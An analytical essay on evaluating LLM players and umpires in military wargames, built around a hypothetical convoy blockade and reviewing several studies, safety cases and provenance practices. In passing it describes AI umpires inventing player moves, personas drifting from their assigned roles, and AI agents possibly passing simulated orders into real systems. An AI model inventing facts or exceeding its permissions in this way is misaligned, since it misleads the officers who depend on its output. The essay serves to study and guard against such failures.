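However many errors the staff plants, they can test reviewers only on mistakes the staff can identify. The staff can plant an impossible speed because it knows what speed is possible, but it cannot plant an order that Red's president would never give because it does not know which orders those are. Catching every planted error therefore shows that a panel can find factual mistakes, but does not test its judgment that Red would fire on the frigate.

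### Wargaming texts by people and by models

In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation, April 2026), Meerveld and colleagues worked with wargaming experts to compare human-written texts with those generated by a language model, for tasks at various stages of a wargame. On every task where a comparison was possible, the model's texts matched or surpassed the human ones in quality, even though its users had minimal training. The researchers conclude that models could support wargaming where expertise is scarce, and they contrast this with the dangers of letting models make the decisions.

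The result applies only to tasks where a comparison was possible. Its reliability depends on how many experts judged each text and whether they knew who had written it. The finding is still believable for work such as writing scenarios, where clarity and usability, which experts can judge, are most of what matters. But the same experts could approve an AI player's order for its clarity without learning anything about Red.

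### A coherent story with broken rules

The experiment that the NATO Joint Warfare Centre ran on 28 November 2025 shows how quality of writing and correctness can come apart. The game, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, tested language models at ruling on moves, helping players, running a side on their own and generating scenarios. It had three phases:

| Phase | What the centre tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
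| AI-only game | Whether AI could play a complete wargame by itself | Strong narrative coherence but "critical procedural failures" |
| First game with people | AI support in ruling on moves, explaining rules and interpreting what players intended | Good at teaching, weak at accurate execution |
| Second game with people | The same support after the staff had put the rules into structured formats | Significant improvement in following rules and in the clarity of rulings |

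A reviewer who read only the story of the first game might have approved it, but checking it against the rulebook would have revealed the failures. The third phase is encouraging because the remedy was simple. However, the centre's announcement gives no error rates, and practice from the first game may account for part of the improvement in the second game with people.

Some wargaming software explicitly instructs a language model to write a coherent story. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program built by In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Human or AI players write what they would do in ordinary language, and a language model acting as "control", the equivalent of the White cell, decides what happens. The designers instruct this model to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" and to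 include unexpected consequences. Because the model was told to make the narrative cohesive, the narrative's cohesion is not evidence that the ruling is sound.

Hogan and Brennen report two common faults in these rulings. The model repeats text from an earlier move, or it departs from the players' stated plans, usually by inventing new ones. A reader will notice the repetition, but an invented plan may fit the story perfectly, and only someone who compares the ruling with the players' orders will find it. For the convoy, the model might write that Blue's frigate opened fire first when Blue had ordered it to hold fire.

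They also tested Snow Globe's realism by changing the personas of the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both wanted to control the same province. A "dove" was to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" was to pursue national aims even if that meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs with two doves, in four of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and in 14 of 20 with two hawks.

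The increase with two hawks is too large to be chance, though the difference between one and four could easily be chance. The increase is also what anyone would expect, which gives the result face validity. But the personas almost determined the outcome, and Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities. They contrast their result with Lamparth and colleagues' finding that players' backgrounds made no difference to the models' choices. One possible reason is that Snow Globe's personas specify what each leader wants, while "pacifist" and "sociopath" describe only a temperament.

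### "Seemed accurate"

The CIA and In-Q-Tel used Snow Globe in April 2025 for a game about how intelligence officers work with AI. Six people developed a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant running on GPT-4o, a model long since superseded. The players chose their assistants' personas from six options, including Pacifist, Aggressor and Strategist. They used the assistants to find facts, explain events, compare courses of action and draft recommendations.

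The players liked the assistants. Brennan and colleagues report that respondents to a survey after the game rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all agreed that it "seemed accurate". The results are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests that only four of the six players answered.

In the chat logs, only one player, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. The rest had little basis for judging accuracy beyond what they already knew and how the answers read. Brennan and colleagues report no comparison of the answers with the facts, so the survey recorded only impressions of accuracy. Much of the content could not be checked, because the countries in the scenario had fictional names and the assistants mixed invented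 details with real ones. The designers regard such invention as an advantage in a game.

The convoy staff could answer the same question by measurement. After the game, they would draw 50 factual statements from the assistants' answers, such as the range of a missile or the wording of a treaty, and have someone look each one up. If 41 were correct, they would know the assistants were right about 82 per cent of the time on facts of that kind. They could then compare this figure with the players' guesses.

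Expectations can also make impressions too negative. In a play-test before the April game, the assistants ran on Mistral 7B, a small model with knowledge up to 2022. Several players treated it like a search engine, became frustrated when it failed, and thought less of the whole game as a result. Their low opinion partly reflected the assistant's failure at a task it was never meant to do.

Testing also showed that Mistral 7B's answers often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation, even when this contradicted the persona. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. A reviewer relying on a general impression would probably miss this drift. For example, an AI player told to be an aggressive Red admiral might keep proposing talks about the convoy. Each proposal would look reasonable on its own, and a reviewer might praise its restraint. The drift becomes visible only when someone compares the answers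 of several personas and finds that they all propose negotiation.

### High ratings and wrong forecasts

In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) report unusually strong expert approval for two military models. A panel of 47 senior officers gave campaign plans by the first, GIPFEL-I, an average of 8.42 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for plans by human experts. The second, SANDKASTEN-I, creates wargame scenarios and adjudicates moves. The panel rated its scenarios 8.10 for plausibility, and the model's agreement with three human adjudicators on 500 rulings averaged a kappa of 0.89.

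The paper does not support these figures well enough to rely on them. The researchers withhold the training data and the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. They also do not say whether the panel was blinded. The 47 officers who rated the plans appear to be the same officers who annotated the plans used to train GIPFEL-I, since the two groups match in number, ranks and stated average experience.

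The forecasting test is also flawed, because it used decisions from 1945 to 2020 and the model's training text, which runs to 2026, may include their outcomes. The paper calls these cases "historical counterfactuals", but nobody knows the outcome of a true counterfactual. The paper also has smaller contradictions. It gives the panel's average experience as 23 years, but the figures for each rank produce an average of 25.4. It is dated January 2026, but it lists a version from the fourth quarter of that year as already existing.

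With those reservations, the paper's own numbers illustrate how far approval can be from accuracy:

| Source of the plans and forecasts | Panel's rating of the plans | Forecasts correct at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| GIPFEL-I | 8.42 | 73.2% |
| Human experts | 7.89 | 68.4% |
| Claude 2 | 6.91 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 | 6.73 | 64.1% |
| GIPFEL-I without its component for handling time | 7.89 | 68.9% |
| GIPFEL-I without its component for combining documents | 7.61 | 70.1% |

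The highest-rated model was still wrong on more than a quarter of its 12-month forecasts and 41 per cent of its 60-month forecasts. The ratings have some value, because they put the first four sources in the same order as their accuracy. But of the two cut-down versions of GIPFEL-I, the higher-rated one forecast less accurately. A panel's preference between two similar models may therefore be a poor guide to which one predicts better.

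SANDKASTEN-I was trained on 45,000 expert rulings, so close agreement (a kappa of 0.89) would show only that it learned to rule as the experts do. That is useful for a staff that wants faster rulings in the same style, but the system would also repeat the experts' mistakes while issuing more than 200 rulings an hour.

### When people rely on the model too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because a machine gave it. Horowitz and Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI aid.

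People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make a staff more trusting without making it better at spotting errors. However, the participants were members of the public, and officers with years of training on Red may behave differently. Identifying an aircraft also has a correct answer, which a forecast about the convoy may never have.

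Explanations may not reduce over-trust, even though they give people something to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. Wargamers have a rule of thumb, which Epstein could not trace to a published source, that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost. If that is true, players will challenge an AI umpire less often if it gives good reasons, even when its ruling is wrong or the reasons are not the ones that produced it.

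### Writing down an estimate first

Some countermeasures have experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make choices about nutrition with an AI's help. Some had to take an extra step before using its advice, such as making their own decision first. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so choosing a design by user satisfaction would have meant choosing a less effective one.

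For the convoy, each specialist would write down a probability that Red fires before seeing the AI player's 65 per cent, then write a second one afterwards. The staff can calculate how much weight the specialist gave to the model:

(second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's forecast − first estimate)

A specialist who moves from 15 per cent to 45 after seeing the model's estimate of 65 has given the model a weight of (45 − 15) ÷ (65 − 15), or 0.6. The change also takes the estimate above Blue's 20 per cent threshold, so Blue would postpone the convoy instead of sending the escort. The specialist should be able to name the fact or argument that justified the change. If the specialist can say only that the model seemed confident, the staff should use the first estimate.

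A weight of 0.6 is not too high in itself, since the model might deserve it. The staff can find out whether its specialists rely on the model at the right times by using short-term questions with known answers. Suppose specialists and model disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions about Red's patrols, and the invented results are:

| Who was right | Questions | Specialist switched to the model's answer |
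|---|---|---|
| Model | 22 | 18 |
| Specialist | 18 | 15 |

The specialists switched to the model's answer just over 80 per cent of the time whether its advice was good or bad, so they could not tell the difference. They ended with 21 correct answers, 18 gained by switching and three kept from their own. They would have had 18 without the model and 22 by always following its advice. Their review of the model's answers added nothing, although each could honestly have said that they had considered the advice and found it convincing.

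The experts' first estimates are also a source separate from the model, so the staff should give Blue's government both sets of figures and label the first set as the experts' own.

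## Combining the evidence into a level of trust

After running its checks, the convoy staff must turn a list of passes and failures into one judgment for Blue's government. A pass and a failure rarely deserve the same weight, so counting the passes is not enough.

### Passes and failures

Call a model sound if its forecasts are good enough for the intended use. Suppose sound models pass a certain check 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 70 per cent, and the staff starts out thinking that its model is equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is sound after a pass is:

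0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%

After a failure, it is:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

The pass raises the staff's confidence in the model by 6 percentage points, and the failure lowers it by 25. Several checks are easier to combine using odds, which start at 1 here. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, and each failure divides them by 3. A model that passes four checks out of five therefore ends with odds of 0.91, or a 48 per cent chance of being sound, which is slightly lower than before testing.

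A failure is stronger evidence than a pass here because the check is easy and most unsound models pass it. With a harder check that only 30 per cent of sound models and 10 per cent of unsound ones could pass, a pass would raise the chance that a model is sound to 75 per cent, while a failure would lower it only to 44. Most checks on an AI player are easy. Any fluent model can write an order that looks plausible, and the random player in Lucca's strategy game never made an illegal move. Predicting a series of crises that began after the model's training would be a hard check, but few staffs could find enough crises.

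Retries make a pass even weaker evidence. If the staff rewrites the prompt after each failure and allows three attempts, about 97 per cent of unsound models will eventually pass (1 − 0.3³), and a pass raises an even prior only to 51 per cent. The record should therefore include the failed attempts.

Nobody knows the real pass rates for an AI Red. Measuring them would take a collection of models already known to be good or bad at predicting what governments do. The arithmetic can help a staff decide which results should worry it most, but a final figure such as "48 per cent sound" would be falsely precise.

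A failed check doesn't support the opposite forecast. If the staff stops trusting an AI player that predicts a Red attack, it goes back to the estimate of attack risk that its other evidence supports, not a lower one.

### Checks that share a weakness

Passing three independent checks would raise the probability that a model is sound from 50 to 68 per cent. But if every unsound model that passes the first check also passes the other two, the probability stays at the 56 per cent reached after the first check.

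A plausible explanation, a colonel's approval and a high score from an AI judge may well not be independent evidence, since a model that writes well but knows nothing about Red could earn all three. The same lack of independence reduces five agreeing models to two or three effective sources. Shared inputs, such as a slanted background paper, can also cause it.

Before adding a check, the staff can ask how often it would catch an unsound model that had passed the earlier checks. If it would hardly ever do so, the time is better spent elsewhere. The staff should count results that one fault could explain as a single piece of evidence, whether they are passes or failures. For example, the AI player fired less when "open fire" moved down the menu, and it also fired more than the human teams did. If the menu order caused both results, the staff has found only one fault.

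### Perry's weighted scores

One way of combining results is to score each of them and give the important ones more weight. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, builds such a scheme on the way officers judge their subordinates. It has three parts:

- Character covers ethics, fairness and safety.
- Competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy.
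- Control covers transparency and accountability, meaning whether people can understand an output, trace it and say who is responsible for it.

The lowest weight is 0.8, for privacy, which secure military networks already help to protect. The highest is 1.5, given to both the model's stored knowledge and its resistance to false statements in a prompt. Avoiding invented facts gets 1.4, because if the model invented a supply shortage, real supplies could go to the wrong place.

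Adding up such scores would let strengths make up for a serious failure. If each of the 22 rows in Perry's scheme counts once, the weights total 26.9. A model that scored zero for avoiding invented facts and full marks for everything else would still get 95 per cent. Character would supply 52 per cent of the total because it has the most rows. Yet Perry calls factual accuracy non-negotiable and would not allow the use of a model that lacked it. To reflect that view, the scheme would need a minimum mark for accuracy that a model had to reach whatever its other marks.

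Perry did not apply the weights numerically, because the benchmarks use different scales. Instead, he compared how 13 models placed on the most heavily weighted tests, and models from OpenAI and Meta ranked highest. The data come from TrustLLM, a set of benchmarks published in 2024, so the models are long superseded. No benchmark covered control, so Perry proposes two new scores for it. Until someone develops them, he proposes that the commander ask two questions: can I understand why the model recommended this, and can I trace the output to its inputs and determine who is responsible if it is wrong?

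None of the tests measures whether a model can predict a foreign government. A good safety score may even be a bad sign, since an AI playing Red may hold fire only because of its safety training. Perry recognises that trust depends on context, and gives the example of his dog, which he trusts around food only while he is in the room. A scheme like his could help the convoy staff choose which models to test, but the staff would still have to test those models on the blockade.

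### Separate grades for source, information and confidence

Intelligence services grade a source and its information separately rather than merging everything into one number, because reliable sources sometimes pass on rumours and unreliable ones sometimes tell the truth. Under the Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, an analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a digit for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F if nobody can judge the source's reliability. The digits run from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 if nobody can judge the information's truth.

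The same AI player can earn different grades for different claims. It has no track record of predicting the intentions of Red's leaders, so its attack forecast would be F6. If it also mentions that Red's law treats an armed escort as an act of war, and an analyst finds that law, that information is graded 1, although the source is still an F. The staff has scored hundreds of its forecasts about daily patrols, so the source might deserve a B or C for those. An analyst in a hurry could mistake a second language model's agreement for independent confirmation and upgrade a forecast that nothing outside the models supports.

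US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, separates the probability of an event from confidence in the judgment. It assigns probability ranges to words, so "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. For example, "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily be relayed to a minister as "an attack is unlikely".

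The distinction between probability and confidence is useful for judging AI outputs. We can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but a model's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of an attack on the frigate has very little evidence to support it. British wargamers have a similar rule for rulings within a game. According to Epstein, under the Ministry of Defence's handbook on influence wargaming, they should state their confidence in each outcome, give the rationale as well as the result, and deliberately try to find fault with the ruling.

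Grading keeps the doubts visible but gives no procedure for choosing a grade. Without breaking any rule, one competent analyst could report low confidence in the convoy results and another could report moderate confidence in the same results.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an explicit, structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft. They start with one main claim, split it into smaller claims that must all hold, attach evidence to each, and record the doubts that remain.

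For the convoy plan, the main claim might be that the AI player can tell whether the chance of an attack is above or below 20 per cent, Blue's threshold for postponing. It would need at least these supporting claims:

- The briefing, force lists and game software are correct. Logs and a check of the lists would support this. A remaining doubt is the slanted background paper.
- The result does not depend on details that Red would never see. The staff has evidence against this claim, because moving one menu option halved the number of attacks.
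- The AI player responds to the things that would influence Red's leaders. It ignored a third country's threat to enter the war, so this claim also fails.
- The AI player's choices resemble those of Red's government. No direct evidence exists.

A safety case requires every claim to hold, so accurate force lists can't offset the failure on menu order as they could in a weighted total. A reader can also see where the argument fails.

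Safety cases are prone to bias because their writers usually know which conclusion their employer wants. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A staff that has already bought an AI wargaming system may likewise be tempted to assume that its outputs are credible. Someone with no stake in the system should therefore look for reasons to doubt them.

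The decision-maker also has to understand the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out tests in which the decision-maker explains the argument unaided, predicts which claims would weaken if one fact changed, and looks for an error planted in the case. For the convoy, the planted error might be a sentence that counts five agreeing models as five independent sources, and a commander who doesn't notice it is not ready to rely on the case.

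### Matlin's five failure modes

Matlin demands an auditable safety case before games with language models inform plans or policy, because in an open-ended game the model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the simulation. He identifies five failure modes, and each could arise in the convoy game:

| Failure mode | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want to postpone the convoy present their preference as a finding of the game |
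| Adjudication opacity | The AI umpire rules that the frigate sank, and nobody can establish which fact or rule led to the ruling |
| Role collapse | The model playing Red's admiral drifts into reasoning like a neutral mediator |
| Escalation through adjudication | Red orders a warning shot, the umpire writes that it hit the bridge, and the next move begins with an attack that nobody ordered |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No run includes the seizure of a Blue ship in another sea, so Blue leaves its ships there unguarded |

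Matlin holds that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety in such settings. This seems right, because several of the failures lie outside the model. Officials could launder a decision through even a flawless model, and escalation through adjudication depends on how the player, the umpire and the staff work together. A benchmark also needs a list of right answers, and no such list can exist for strategic surprise. Epstein cites Downes-Martin's related warning that methods which assume people already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". Benchmarks can still rule a model out, since a model that invents missile ranges on a simple test will probably invent them in a game.

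Matlin adds that a wargame is not a safety case either. A game that exposes no failures may only have been too easy.

His demand is hard to meet. For the convoy plan, the missing evidence is about how Red's leaders behave, and more work on the model will not produce it, so in practice the demand amounts to a ban. Defenders of AI players can reply that human wargames inform plans every year without an auditable case. They have a point, because human games share some of the faults. Downes-Martin, again according to Epstein, names the false belief that umpires are impartial as a main cause of failure in games, and would analyse umpires' behaviour as if they were players. Requiring a case for every consequential wargame would be more consistent. AI games would still need more evidence, because every run shares the model's bias.

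### When lighter requirements are enough

A full safety case can cost more than the mistake it would prevent. A poor study topic would waste a month of two analysts' time, but a safety case that took three people two months would cost three times as much.

Applying Matlin's rule to every seminar and student project would also leave AI tools to governments and large contractors, because few academics, citizens or civil servants could pay for an audit. That would work against the hope in the CSIS paper on democratising wargames that wider access to these tools will bring such people into debates on foreign policy and produce more varied ideas.

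A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that officials should approve models for specific uses rather than certify any model as safe in general. He is concerned that approval has been too broad, but the same reasoning supports a light check for a modest use.

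The US Naval War College used one such arrangement in Global 21, its largest game so far, in which more than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes how analysts fed game data into an AI system called MAGE, which helped to identify key findings. The analysts kept those findings apart from their own and compared the two sets afterwards. They judged the AI tools to be improving but not yet good enough for data this complex. Because the analysts had their own findings, a poor suggestion from MAGE could waste some of their time but could not replace their work.

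Light checks are safe only while the output is used for modest purposes, such as suggesting what to study. A lead from an AI game may at first be only a reason to study missile boats, but six months later a convoy plan may cite it as something "the wargame showed". To prevent that, the staff has to record where each claim came from.

### Simulated claims that lose their label

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people and programs have done to it since. Military staffs had reason to care about it long before AI. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how, on 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American air-defence command. American aircraft took off in response, none of them carrying nuclear weapons. Built-in checks exposed the false warning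 in less than six minutes, and the aircraft returned.

Language models can make the loss of a label harder to notice. In a hypothetical case from Eurasia Review, one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" is lost along the way, and an officer receives three reports that agree because they all describe the same invented event.

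Mistaking repeated text for independent reports can cause a large error. Suppose a genuine report of missile boats loading weapons is four times as likely if Red is preparing an attack as if it isn't, and Blue initially puts the probability that Red is preparing one at 20 per cent. One such report raises the probability to 50 per cent, and three independent ones raise it to 94 per cent. If all three repeat a line from the convoy game, it should stay at 20 per cent.

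Putting a person in charge of the final decision may not help, because approving a decision doesn't correct a false premise behind it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, observes that people who trust human oversight usually picture someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's missile warning to be false. An officer reading three matching, well-written briefings has much less reason for doubt than Petrov had, unless the record shows that the briefings came from the same source.

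For every claim that leaves the convoy game, the record should contain:

1. The exercise and run, with a statement that the event is fictional.
2. Who or what produced the claim, whether an AI player, an umpire, a human player or an analyst.
3. The model's version and the documents it had read.
4. A link from every later summary back to the original.
5. Whether anyone has confirmed the underlying event outside the game, and how.
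6. The approved uses and the date on which approval ends.

The second item can take a lot of work. The simulation in Global 21 required minute-by-minute tactical decisions, which a small group of watch officers made within the commanders' orders. Compton and colleagues report that several analysts worked to distinguish those decisions from the commanders' own. Without that effort, a later reader could have credited an admiral with a watch officer's decision.

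A label in a file header is easily lost when someone copies a paragraph, so the text itself should also show that an event is simulated. "In the game, the AI player ordered an attack" stays clear when copied, more so than "Red will attack". A label also cannot stop an AI agent that has access to live messaging from using it. An article in Eurasia Review proposes giving such agents permissions that cover only named effects and expire. It also proposes that exercise directors test the boundary between exercise and reality by removing a label, replaying an old briefing or sending a simulated order towards a real service, then measuring what got through. The article is an opinion piece and reports no case of an AI exercise causing such a breach.

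### Grading the convoy forecast

All the results below are invented.

| Check | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Failed: nearly every explanation cited the escort, but removing the frigate made no clear difference | Tested on a version that the vendor has since replaced |
| Repeated runs | Red fires in 16 of 20 runs | Describes the model, not Red |
| Irrelevant changes | Passed with synonyms; failed when "open fire" moved down the menu (8 of 20) | Does not show which layout predicts better |
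| Relevant changes | Failed: a third country's threat made no difference (17 of 20). Responded to Red's objective (3 of 20 when told to avoid war) | The staff supplied the objective |
| Coherence | Failed: the three answers about sailing and firing contradict one another | Does not show which answer is wrong |
| Other models | Five models fire in 54 to 82 per cent of runs | Worth about 1.5 to 2.8 sources; four of them drop to 24 per cent or less when told that war is a 40 per cent risk |
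| Separate sources | A specialist puts the chance at 15 per cent; a game-theory model predicts that Red holds fire | Both depend on the assumed risk of war |
| Human players | 12 of 40 teams fire, against 28 AI runs on the same set-ups | The players are not Red's leaders |
| Short-term forecasts | Passed: beat the base rate on 300 daily questions | None involved an escorted convoy |
| Expert review | Caught 18 of 20 impossible speeds but only 7 of 20 orders that exceeded the navy's authority | Cannot test whether Red's president would order an attack |

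The AI player is good enough for choosing a study topic. The attacks depend so heavily on what Red wants and how likely its leaders think war is that these may be a better topic than the missile boats' rules for opening fire. The two analysts should start with the risk of war. They should also add seizing a ship in another sea to the list of possible responses, since human teams came up with it and the AI player never did. The staff should rerun the test of stated reasons on the new version of the AI player before relying on any reason it gives.

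The AI player's percentage should have no weight in choosing the convoy plan. The failures on menu order and on the third country's threat are enough to exclude it, and the good patrol forecasts don't offset them because they concern a different question. Agreement among the five models doesn't justify using the percentage either, since most of them changed their answer once the staff stated a risk of war.

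Without the AI player, Blue has two estimates, the specialist's 15 per cent and the human teams' 30 per cent, the second with an interval of 18 to 45 per cent. Using AI runs to refine the human teams' estimate would narrow that interval by only about two points, so leaving them out loses very little precision. The two estimates lie on either side of the 20 per cent threshold, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to send the escort, and the staff should tell the government that.

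A report to the commander might read:

> We judge that Red is unlikely (a chance of roughly 20 to 45 per cent) to fire on the frigate within 48 hours of its entering the blockade zone. Our confidence is low. The judgment rests mainly on 40 games in which our own people played Red, and 12 of those teams fired. Our specialist on Red's navy puts the chance lower, at 15 per cent. The government prefers to postpone if the chance is above 20 per cent, and we cannot tell from our evidence which side of that line the true figure is on. An AI player also took Red's part and usually fired. We gave this result no weight because it changed when we reordered a list of options but not when we added a third country's threat to enter the war. The AI player's percentages are therefore unsuitable for quoting as forecasts. The AI games did suggest that Red's decision may depend on how likely its leaders think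 firing is to start a war. Two analysts are now studying that question, and if they find that Red's leaders consider war improbable, we will raise our estimate. Every AI order mentioned here comes from an exercise and is not a report of anything Red has done. The exercise log lists the model versions, instructions and runs.

Other offices will shorten this report, so the staff should write the short version: "Red is unlikely to fire on the frigate. Our confidence is low, and we have not relied on AI forecasts."
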